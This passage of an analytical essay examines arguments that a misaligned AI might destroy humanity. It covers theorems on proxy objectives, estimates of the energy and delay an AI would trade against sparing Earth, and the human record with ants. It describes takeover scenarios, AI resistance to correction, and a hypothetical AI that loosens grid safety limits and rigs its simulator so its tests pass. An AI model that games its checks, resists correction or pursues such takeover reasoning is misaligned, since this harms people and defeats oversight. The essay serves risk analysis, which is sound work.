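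Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a precise version of this claim. In their model, *L* attributes of the world matter to a human, whose utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives the AI a proxy for *U* that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. The AI then changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. The human doesn't know which path the AI will take, so the theorems have to hold for every path.

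Under Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This may do little harm if the floors are comfortable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the human ends up arbitrarily badly off:

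- For any level of utility *u*, the states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something eventually takes the human's utility below *u*, however low *u* is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the compactness condition is necessary. Without it, the AI can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while repeatedly returning the human's utility to at least *u*.

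### An example with three attributes

Suppose people care about food, housing and clean air, and 12 units of resources must cover all three. Human utility is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the three amounts, so doubling any of them adds one point and halving it subtracts one. (The example fits Theorem 2 exactly if each attribute is measured by its logarithm.) The proxy counts food and housing the same way but omits clean air. The AI starts with 2 units in food, 2 in housing and 8 in clean air, and moves resources from clean air to the other two in equal amounts.

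| Food | Housing | Clean air | Proxy score | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.64 | 5.64 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 5.15 | 1.82 |
| 5.9995 | 5.9995 | 0.001 | 5.17 | −4.80 |

At first the AI does what its designers hoped, and utility rises from 5 to 6. After that, the proxy keeps improving while people become worse off. Between the last two rows, utility falls by more than 6 points while the proxy gains only 0.02. The proxy can never exceed 5.17, but utility falls without limit as clean air approaches zero.

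The result depends on diminishing returns. If human utility were simply the total number of units, it would stay at 12 however the AI moved them, and extra food would fully make up for lost air. Theorem 2 does not apply to that case because the compactness condition fails. The result also depends on how low clean air can fall. If it could not fall below 1 unit, utility would never drop below 4.92, which is almost what people had at the start.

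Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls. Rewarding any other pair of attributes has the same result in the long run.

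The model doesn't represent death, because utility is only a number and no special value stands for death. Omitting something from the proxy would kill people if they need it to live and its lowest possible level is below what they need. If the proxy covered food, housing and clean air but left out freedom, the same reasoning would predict that people would be well fed but have no freedom, so they would be disempowered but not extinct. The theorem therefore supports only part of premise 2. It shows that an AI can value much of what humans value and still give zero weight to something they depend on, but concluding that this would cause extinction requires knowing what the proxy omits.

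### Keeping the human involved

One remedy in the paper is to forbid the AI from affecting any attribute that the proxy omits. The proxy can then match true utility over the states the AI may reach, so raising one raises the other. In the example, however, the AI could do nothing useful under this rule, because clean air would stay at 8 and food and housing already divide the other 4 units in the best way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that it is hard to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

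Their other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the AI off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the AI can waste resources freely, since it could destroy a huge amount of clean air for a tiny gain in food before anyone reacted. The safest course is then to switch it off at once. If the AI wastes nothing, the human can do better by rewarding it for increasing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from each additional unit of resources. At the start of the example these are food and housing, so the proxy is good. At 4 units each, all three sensitivities are equal, so the human should stop the AI there.

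Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the human rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds everything else fixed. In the example, the AI would first balance food against clean air at 5 units each, then raise housing, and continue in this way towards 4 units of each.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, these remedies require an AI that changes the world slowly compared with human reactions and doesn't interfere when people change its objective. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, a powerful AI would have a reason to interfere. The remedies work for an AI that humans can still correct, so they give little reassurance if premise 1 is true.

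### Rewarding outcomes or actions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy omits whole attributes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) allow the proxy to be wrong in any way and ask how much information about human preferences it would need to contain to be safe.

They distinguish two kinds of objective. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, regardless of how the AI brought them about. A deontological objective scores the AI's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what humans do. Scoring outcomes lets designers reward an AI for curing cancer even if they don't know how to cure it themselves. But the AI then searches a vast space of strategies, including ones that nobody would have approved.

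In the model, a true reward between −1 and 1 represents how much the designer likes each outcome. The AI sees only a proxy reward. It knows its environment, and it picks whichever policy has the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues then define catastrophe by comparing the true reward with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes.
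- The primordial value is the best expected reward when a fully capable agent maximises an objective that contains no such information.

For example, if an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot's joints, the robot falls over and lies there, and the world remains roughly as good as it was. If a superintelligent robot instead maximises the score an untrained network gives its camera images, it does everything it can to bring about some arbitrary scene, perhaps one that looks nothing like the world people know. Almost all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to the designer, so the primordial value is close to zero. Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the two baselines and count any performance below it as catastrophic.

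The true reward can fall below zero. An agent that maximised the negative of the true reward, the model's equivalent of a hostile AI, would typically do far worse than the primordial value. The catastrophe in the theorem is the kind that results from indifference.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Let *v* be the safety threshold, and let *q* be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The main theorem is that a proxy can reach the threshold on average only if

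bits about human preferences in the proxy ≥ *D*(*v* ‖ *q*) / *p*

where

*D*(*v* ‖ *q*) = *v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))

*D* grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. Dividing by *p* multiplies this by roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify, since most of them will turn out to be impossible.

As a rough illustration, suppose the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and the environment allows only one of them, but the designer doesn't know which. The AI will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the allowed group. To be confident of a good result, the designer has to make sure a safe outcome has the highest proxy reward in most of the 1,000 groups, which takes about 1,000 times as much information as doing so for one group.

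For example, if *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, a safe proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte, but a person choosing between two options provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion such choices.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. They imagine an AI that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the full record of future requests, data and test results. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula does not require a full specification. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, ten bits would be enough to pick out a safe one, however long its description was. Their figure is about right only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, like meaningful sentences among random strings of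 letters.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one reward tells you nothing about the others. Real preferences are related. For example, someone who doesn't want to suffocate on Monday won't want to suffocate on Tuesday either. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole cluster is. They argue that the bound remains just as large if all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable or unattainable together.

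The size of the multiplier depends heavily on that condition. If a cluster instead contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, at least one of them is attainable about 63 per cent of the time, and the multiplier falls from a billion to less than two. An AI that wants people to stay alive has an enormous number of ways to achieve it, so the independent case may be closer to the truth for human survival, while the pessimistic case may be closer for a very specific preference.

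Another assumption is that an AI can't learn anything about what its designer wants from knowing which outcomes are attainable. But humans evolved on Earth and like many things that Earth already provides, such as breathable air. An AI could therefore learn something about human preferences by looking at the world, which Marklund and colleagues list as one way to ease the problem.

### Why competence is the danger

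In this model, incompetence is safe, which is unusual for a theory of accidents. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes software for an electricity grid. If the AI does nothing, the grid works as well as before. If it acts at random, it is unlikely even to produce a code change that the engineers would accept. But suppose it is highly capable and its proxy counts power cuts and passed simulation tests. Most power cuts occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the new code still passes. Power cuts become rarer, but eventually a catastrophic one occurs.

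The designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers can usually correct a flawed reward after seeing how it fails, and that most examples in earlier research were harmless. They worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

However, the safety of random behaviour is an assumption, based on the cases of the robot and the grid. The theorem is significant only where random behaviour does much better than competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal. This is plausible for a machine that begins with no power in a world that already works well. It is less plausible for a machine that already controls something dangerous, because its random actions could do great damage.

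Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an AI's competence can help. Their constrained AI starts from the best uninformed policies and receives a penalty for moving away from them. A parameter λ sets how strongly the proxy counts against the penalty. At zero the AI ignores the proxy, and as λ grows the AI approaches the full optimiser. For any positive amount of information about human preferences, some proxy and some value of λ give a better result than the contemporary value. This requires only some chance that the starting policies differ in how good they really are. The proof uses a proxy made of a small amount of the true reward plus random noise. A small step in the direction of this proxy improves the result on average.

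They call this Goldilocks' Law. The food and housing example follows the same pattern, since the AI is useful until it has moved 4 units out of clean air and harmful if it goes much further. But the theorem shows only that a good setting exists, not how to find it, and the improvement might be tiny.

### How well the models describe real systems

In Marklund and colleagues' model, catastrophe means that the value to the designer falls below a threshold. Human extinction would presumably qualify, but so would a large enough blackout. The theorem establishes that the average result is below the threshold when a proxy contains too little information, but not how far below. Only an AI with a completely uninformative proxy is guaranteed to do no better than the primordial value, and no developer would train a system on such a proxy.

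Developers also don't train systems on outcomes alone. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which is a kind of imitation. In later training, developers often penalise it for moving too far from that starting point, and Marklund and colleagues cite this penalty as a practical way to constrain capability. Their theorem on constraints may therefore describe present practice better than their theorem on unlimited optimisation.

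They argue that imitation is not enough because the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things humans do not know how to do, which requires objectives that score outcomes. A rule about actions, such as never changing a safety limit, would have prevented the disaster in the grid example, but it would also have blocked the change in any case where it was a good idea. Developers can combine the two, using outcomes to define success and rules to exclude certain methods, but neither theorem covers this combination.

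Both models also assume an AI that keeps optimising a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they are more careful about the systems themselves. Developers often stop training early and then release a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it might still behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when systems of this kind are safe.

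## Physical estimates of what an AI would gain from Earth and lose by sparing it

Premise 4 is that an AI would gain more than it loses by taking what humans live on. The models show what follows if this is true, but estimating the gains and losses requires physics. Figures with a named source are published, and the rest are rough calculations, mostly multiplication, from the stated inputs and standard constants.

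### Bodies and forests as fuel

The slogan about atoms suggests starting with human bodies. The world had more than 8 billion people in 2023, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, a paper on farming and conservation. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* gives an adult man's average weight as 66 kg and the food energy in his body as 143,771 kilocalories. Counting everybody as an adult man overstates humanity's total mass and food energy, which favours the argument from atoms.

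Humanity weighs about 5.3 × 10¹¹ kg and Earth about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, so human bodies make up about one part in 11 trillion of Earth's mass. Their atoms are also abundant elsewhere. Humans contain 60 million tonnes of carbon, while carbonate rocks contain 1.8 billion billion tonnes, 30 billion times as much, according to a table in *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of "Greenness" and Relevance to "Fossil C"?*

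As fuel, each human body holds about 600 million joules, and all of them together hold 4.8 × 10¹⁸ joules. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere as 1,360 watts per square metre and Earth's surface area as 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. A sphere intercepts sunlight over an area equal to a quarter of its surface, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Sunlight therefore delivers as much energy in 28 seconds as all human bodies hold.

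The rest of the biosphere is worth more. Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. He warned that he was quoting the figure from memory and had not calculated it in years.

The energy stored in living things can be estimated from their mass. The standard source for that mass is *The biomass distribution on Earth*, a census by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018). BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, quotes their total as about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. About 470 billion tonnes of this is on land, according to LibreTexts' *Biomass of organisms living in different environments*, although the ocean covers 71 per cent of Earth's surface. The estimate doubles the carbon to get the dry weight, using the factor for plants in *Unveiling patterns in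 human dominated landscapes*. Burning a kilogram of dry wood releases roughly 18 million joules (18 MJ), and the estimate applies that value to everything alive.

| | Dry matter per square metre | Energy per square metre | Days of sunlight, at the top of the atmosphere | Days of sunlight, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 6.4 kg | 114 MJ | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Whole surface | 2.2 kg | 39 MJ | 1.3 | 1.9 |

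The last two columns average over day and night, and the final one leaves out the 30 per cent of sunlight that Earth reflects. Soares's factor of ten is therefore about twice the ratio for land and five times the ratio for the whole planet. If the AI used something like today's solar panels, which turn about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, the ratios would rise to about 28 for land and 9 for the whole planet, the second of which is close to Soares's figure. However, an engine that burned the forests would waste energy too.

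His argument doesn't depend on the exact factor. Since an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, the biosphere only has to yield more energy than it takes to collect. Wood clearly does, and even human bodies probably do, since boiling off the water in one takes only about a sixth of its chemical energy.

How much the biosphere's energy would matter to an AI depends on how much energy the AI already has. The whole biosphere holds about 2 × 10²² joules, or 30 years of humanity's present energy use, which would be a large gain for an AI that runs on today's power stations. An AI that collected all the sunlight falling on Earth would receive that much in a little over a day. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the Sun's total output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and an AI that captured all of it would receive the same amount in 50 microseconds. Christiano's claim that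 the biosphere's energy is a rounding error is true for an AI with the Sun's whole output, but not for one that runs on today's power stations.

### Heat from industry

An AI could also kill people with its waste heat, without wanting anything from them. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, even if it comes from a clean source such as fusion. The effect is tiny at present. Balbi and Lingam calculate that humanity's energy use, averaged over the globe, amounts to 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

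They estimate the warming from a larger amount by balancing the energy that Earth receives against the energy it radiates:

Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1

Here *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *S* is the incoming sunlight of 1,360 watts per square metre, *A* is the reflected share of 0.3, and *T*₀ is Earth's present average temperature of 288 kelvin (K), or 15 °C. The fourth root appears because a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

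Balbi and Lingam use the equation to estimate how long a growing civilisation could last, but it can also be used to calculate how much heat would ruin the planet. Warming of 12 K is about 4.2 per cent of 288 K, and 1.042 to the fourth power is about 1.18. Waste heat would therefore have to reach 42 watts per square metre, nearly 18 per cent of the 238 watts per square metre that Earth absorbs from the Sun. The table gives the equivalent figures for the other thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

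| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat per square metre | Multiple of today's | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity | 20 watts | 500 | 9 |
| 12 K | Large areas too hot for placental mammals, including humans | 42 watts | 1,060 | 10 |
| 42 K | Moist greenhouse, in which the planet can lose much of its water | 172 watts | 4,300 | 12 |

At the 2 per cent annual growth that Balbi and Lingam give for the industrial era, energy use doubles every 35 years, so ten doublings take about 350 years. Machines that build more machines could increase energy use much faster. For an industry of such machines to make Earth uninhabitable within a few months, as MIRI claims it could, energy use would have to double about every seven to ten days, starting from today's level. An AI that began with a single one-gigawatt power station would need 14 more doublings to reach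 that level.

The equation gives the temperature at which Earth eventually settles, and the oceans would also slow the warming towards it. Heating the top 70 metres of the sea by 12 K takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ joules, which would take nearly two years to supply at the rate in the table. But an industry that doubled every ten days could supply that much heat in a month after four or five further doublings. The timescale of months in MIRI's claim is therefore arithmetically possible, if anything can grow that fast.

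None of the thresholds marks the point at which every human would die. People could live near the poles with 12 K of warming, or in cooled buildings with more, as long as they could still get food and power. But Balbi and Lingam think their equation underestimates the warming, since it leaves out changes to the atmosphere. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36 K, while a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

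Solar power on the ground heats the planet less, because the sunlight reaches Earth anyway. The extra warming comes from dark panels absorbing light that Earth would otherwise reflect. If perfectly black panels covered the entire surface, the equation gives 27 K of warming, but the loss of every field and forest would kill people before the heat did.

### Enclosing the Sun

Soares's example of death as a side effect is a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. A planet of radius *R* at distance *d* from its star blocks a disc of area π*R*² out of a sphere of area 4π*d*², so its share is *R*²/(4*d*²).

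Without that share, Earth would have only its interior heat. Balbi and Lingam estimate that radioactivity supplies 0.074 watts per square metre of this heat. The same energy balance then gives a surface temperature of about 38 K, or −235 °C, cold enough to freeze the air.

Earth might not freeze if an AI built solar collectors around the Sun, because the collectors would have to get rid of heat. If they orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does and radiate evenly in all directions, Earth receives as much energy as before, but as infrared. Soares's prediction that the biosphere would freeze therefore holds only if the AI sends its waste heat elsewhere or takes the Sun apart. Harvests would fail either way, because plants cannot grow on infrared light.

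Christiano considers industrial by-products a much more important and more intuitively plausible threat than the Dyson sphere. He expects that development at full speed would wreck the human habitat, killing many people incidentally. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to go from today's level to the Sun's full output, but Earth would be in serious trouble after about ten doublings. An AI that expanded as fast as it could on Earth would ruin the climate long before it had enclosed the Sun. It could avoid this by moving its industry into space early, since heat released there mostly misses Earth. In Christiano's account, an AI that spared humanity would lose mainly what it gave up by moving early, or by growing more slowly until then.

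### The price of a month

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth liveable would delay an AI by something more like a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Both figures are judgements rather than results from a model of how the AI's industry would grow.

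Delay puts galaxies permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding. Ord calculates that about 20 billion galaxies can still be reached from here at the speed of light, and that about three become unreachable each year. The volume of the reachable region shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year. This proportion is nearly the same for any spacecraft that travels at more than 2 per cent of the speed of light.

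A month's delay therefore loses the AI about one part in 60 billion. Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans, which on Ord's figures equals a delay of between two days and five years. Greenblatt's "well less than one billionth" is also consistent with Ord's figures. Ord's work only converts a delay into a loss, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm the one-month figure.

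Christiano adds that on views like MIRI's, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. Faster industrial growth would make the danger more sudden, but it would also let an AI move off Earth sooner, so the AI would lose less by sparing the people there.

These shares depend on the AI reaching other galaxies. Ord describes the engineering as very demanding, since a spacecraft would have to survive for millions of years and then slow down at its destination. His figures also assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. An AI confined to the solar system would instead lose sunlight by delaying. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a one-year delay would again waste roughly one part in 5 billion, this time of the Sun's remaining light.

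Soares suggests that burning the biosphere could gain an AI extra galaxies by speeding everything up. By the same figures, an AI with the Sun's whole output would save 50 microseconds, which would gain it less than one star on average. An AI limited to the sunlight that falls on Earth would save 1.3 days and gain about a hundredth of a galaxy, or perhaps a billion stars. That is a trivial share of the total but still an enormous amount of material.

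### When delay is expensive

A patient AI without rivals would lose one part in 60 billion by sparing Earth. Greenblatt warns that the loss could be much higher for an AI that is in effect impatient, so that it loses more than one part in a million from a month's delay. Slight impatience would be enough. If an AI valued results 1 per cent less for each year of delay, it would lose about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month, 50 million times the patient AI's loss. Even a discount of a thousandth of 1 per cent a year would bring the loss to nearly one part in a million. Billy Brown's restless machine of 1999 would lose far more.

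Competition has a similar effect. Christiano points out that going a couple of days faster gains almost nothing for a society of AIs, but can give one of them a much larger share. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every week. If one pauses for two days to protect humans, it ends up 18 per cent smaller than the other. If it pauses for a month, it ends up one-twentieth of the other's size and has probably lost. Greenblatt also thinks such a race would be dangerous to humans if the AIs can't agree on a common limit.

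An AI that spared humanity would also have to use resources on security. Soares thinks that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them so closely that they could never build a rival superintelligence. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make humans very unlikely to cause serious trouble. Using a kilowatt to watch each person would take 8 trillion watts, which is 2 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output but about 40 per cent of all the energy humanity uses today. Soares's point is strongest soon after a takeover, when the AI is weak, and Christiano's applies once it has grown.

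### Saving the planet, the people or only their minds

The cost also depends on what the AI spares. Greenblatt distinguishes three options, in order of decreasing cost:

- **Preserving Earth** means keeping industry from doing catastrophic damage to the environment. Greenblatt thinks this would still probably cost less than a billionth of the AI's resources.
- **Sheltering humans** means keeping people physically alive in protected habitats while the AI boils the oceans or uses up the rest of the planet.
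- **Keeping only uploads** means scanning people's brains and running the minds on computers. Greenblatt suggests a cost of about a trillionth, and possibly less.

An AI that stays in the solar system could lose more by sparing Earth than these fractions suggest. Earth has only three-millionths of the Sun's mass but about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted solid material close to the Sun would give up much of it. Earth becomes negligible only when the AI can use the Sun's own matter or other stars.

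Shelters would take little energy by comparison. Yudkowsky notes in his 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everybody alive. This is 2 parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. The figure covers only what bodies use, and growing food under lamps would take far more. A hundred times as much would still be only 2 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output, but it would be four times humanity's present energy use. An AI would therefore find it hard to shelter everybody before it had expanded into space, and until then people would still need a working Earth.

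Keeping people as uploads would take the fewest resources because uploads need neither air nor food, but it is debatable whether this counts as sparing anyone. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. The small amount of resources uploads need is therefore little comfort to people who want to go on living in their bodies.

### Why a tiny gain can be enough

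Yudkowsky wrote the sunlight essay against the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If an AI left a gap in a Dyson sphere to let Earth have its sunlight, it would lose the same share of the sun's energy as $77.18 is of $170 billion, the fortune of the French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault at the time. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich, since he would also have to want to.

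The comparison gives a feeling for the other shares too.

| What the AI gives up | Share | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One day of expansion | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 9 cents |
| One month of expansion | 1 in 60 billion | $2.80 |
| One year of expansion | 1 in 5 billion | $34 |
| Earth's sunlight | 1 in 2.2 billion | $77 |

The last row gives a share of one star's output, while the other rows give shares of everything within the AI's reach. The $77 figure therefore greatly overstates what Earth's sunlight is worth to an AI that goes on to collect the light of billions of galaxies. For such an AI, most of the loss from sparing Earth comes from delay.

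All of these amounts are greater than zero, so they satisfy the inequality *c* > *w* + *b* when *w* and *b* are zero. If the AI values everything it could ever obtain at 1, a month's delay makes *c* about 0.00000000002. A wholly indifferent AI would let humans die to avoid that loss, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right on this narrow point.

But if *w* is a billionth, it is 60 times larger than *c*, and the AI accepts the delay. Yudkowsky agrees in his essay that a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth could keep us alive if something wanted it to, and that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. He and Christiano disagree much less about how much an AI would lose by sparing us than about whether it would care at all. A *w* of a billionth would not be enough if the AI were in a race or discounted the future by 1 per cent a year.

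Yudkowsky compares trading with the AI for sunlight to selling Arnault a cookie for $77, which works only if Arnault can't buy one for less elsewhere.

The essay also considers an AI that is content with a few billion watts, for which *c* would be zero. Yudkowsky replies that a company would find such an AI unprofitable and build another. The lazy AI might also create a hard-working one to serve it. And if training produces a jumble of a hundred different wants, more energy could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better. This last reply is the strongest, but the gain may be very small. An AI that has already done nearly everything it wants has a small *c* for that reason alone, and a small drawback or a slight concern for humans would then outweigh it.

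### Whether anyone could take a planet apart

These estimates assume technologies that nobody has built, the most ambitious of which is dismantling whole worlds. The post *on eating the sun* (2025) presents the Sun as the obvious target, since it contains most of the mass within four light-years and a computer's theoretical limits depend on its mass and energy. One commenter objected to how casually people talk about this. The commenter equated "within 10,000 years" with science fiction, and thought we probably wouldn't and shouldn't do it if humanity stayed in control. This objection is mainly to the aim and the timescale, and doesn't settle whether the engineering is possible.

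Taking Earth apart against its own gravity would require at least about 2 × 10³² joules. The Sun's whole output would supply this in about a week, but the sunlight that falls on Earth would take 40 million years. An AI would therefore have to capture much of the Sun's light before it could take Earth apart quickly. Taking the Sun apart using only its own light would take about 20 million years, so a faster method would need another source of energy.

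An AI could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, without using Earth's material. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the shell would have an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. If the collectors weighed a kilogram per square metre, Mercury would contain enough mass for all of them, and a shell closer to the Sun would need less. This would leave Earth intact but in the dark. The AI would first have to mine most of a planet and keep a vast number of machines in orbit, though, and nobody knows how quickly it could do that.

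Ruining the climate would take much less new technology than boiling the oceans, but it would still be hard to do with waste heat. At roughly 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon, all the coal, oil and gas in the carbon table could supply enough waste heat to sustain 12 K of warming for only about three weeks. To sustain it for longer, an AI would need fusion, a huge expansion of nuclear fission, or sunlight beamed down from space. Burning the fuel would also add more carbon to the air than the air now contains, and the greenhouse effect would outlast the heat of the fires. That damage would require only physics that humans have already mastered, but it would probably kill more slowly and less completely than boiling the oceans.

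## The record of humans with ants and other species

Humans are far more powerful than ants and mostly indifferent to them. The ant comparison is therefore partly a factual claim that a stronger species will destroy a weaker one it has nothing against. Biologists have collected a lot of data relevant to this claim.

### What building and farming do to ants

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) combines 489 studies and estimates that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or 2.5 million for every person. They contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth as much as humanity and more than all wild birds and mammals together. The estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter, since biologists have made few suitable counts in Africa and northern Asia. But it fits a separate estimate in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial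 arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), which implies about 20 million tonnes of ants by dry weight, roughly half of it carbon. Nobody counted the world's ants before there were cities and farms, so we can't work out from either total how many ants people have killed.

The closest test of the construction-site story comes from a housing development in an old apple orchard in Indiana, where builders stripped each plot of plants and topsoil before putting up a house. In *The Effect of Urbanization on Ant Abundance and Diversity*, Buczkowski and Richmond (2012) surveyed the ants on 15 plots before, during and after construction. Each time, they searched the ground and laid out ten cards baited with peanut butter and corn syrup on each plot.

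| | Before building | During building | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait cards with ants, out of 10 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Ant species per plot | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Ant species on all 15 plots | 20 | 3 | 4 |

Buczkowski and Richmond describe most of the missing species as permanently lost, although one year is a short time to judge that. They also sampled 51 finished houses and found more ants around the older ones. Three-quarters of these were pavement ants, a hardy species that does well in towns.

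About 40 per cent of the owners had used outdoor pest control in the previous three years, with no detectable effect on the total number of ants. This doesn't prove that the poison failed, because people with more ants may be more likely to buy it. Still, the builders, who weren't thinking about ants, did far more measurable damage to them than the owners who were trying to kill them, which is a point in favour of the by-product route.

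Farming has similar effects. According to a review by Fajemisin, Suarez and Tooker (2026), *The functional role of ants in no‐till cropping systems*, yearly ploughing eliminated one species of harvester ant from fields in central Spain. At 90 sites in North Carolina and Virginia, 13 of the 17 common ant species turned up more often where farmers disturbed the soil less. In the grasslands studied in *Direct and indirect effects of land‐use intensification on ant communities*, mowing reduced the number of ant species more than any other practice did.

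Tropical plantations have an even larger effect. *Trophic Change and Community Decline in Acrobat Ants After Rainforest Conversion* cites a result that ant numbers are more than 75 per cent lower in oil palm than in rainforest, and more than 80 per cent lower in rubber. For ground-foraging ants, however, *The effects of forest conversion to oil palm on ground-foraging ant communities* reports more individuals from oil palm than from forest, but only 105 species compared with 181. About 65 per cent of the forest species did not appear in the plantations.

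Ants as a group often survive at a site while many of the original ant species disappear. *Biodiversity on Broadway* (Pećarević, Danoff-Burg and Dunn, 2010) found native and introduced ants living on the strips between traffic lanes in New York. *Urban tropical forest islets as hotspots of ants in general*, a study of sacred groves, found that as the surroundings became more urban, native ants became scarcer and one invasive species became more common, while the total number of ants hardly changed.

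### Whether any ants have died out

The argument's conclusion is about extinction, and the evidence on ant extinctions is poor. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists 58 insect species as extinct on its Red List, the standard register of threatened and extinct species. Published lists of these insects include no ants.

Few ant species have been assessed for extinction risk. AntWiki's *Conservation status* counts 141 ants on the Red List, about 1 per cent of the known species and subspecies. A report from IUCN (2024) lists 14 members in its ant specialist group, which planned to assess 50 species and reassess another 50 by 2025. Researchers quoted in Senckenberg's *Ants Worldwide* think there are two to three times as many ant species as the roughly 14,000 described so far, so some could go extinct before anyone names them.

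*Deforestation and apparent extinctions of endemic forest beetles in Madagascar* attributes the low official figures for threatened insects to a lack of knowledge. Where biologists have looked closely, insects are about as badly off as other animals. In Finland, for example, 12 per cent of beetle species are threatened or nationally extinct, compared with 15 per cent of bird species.

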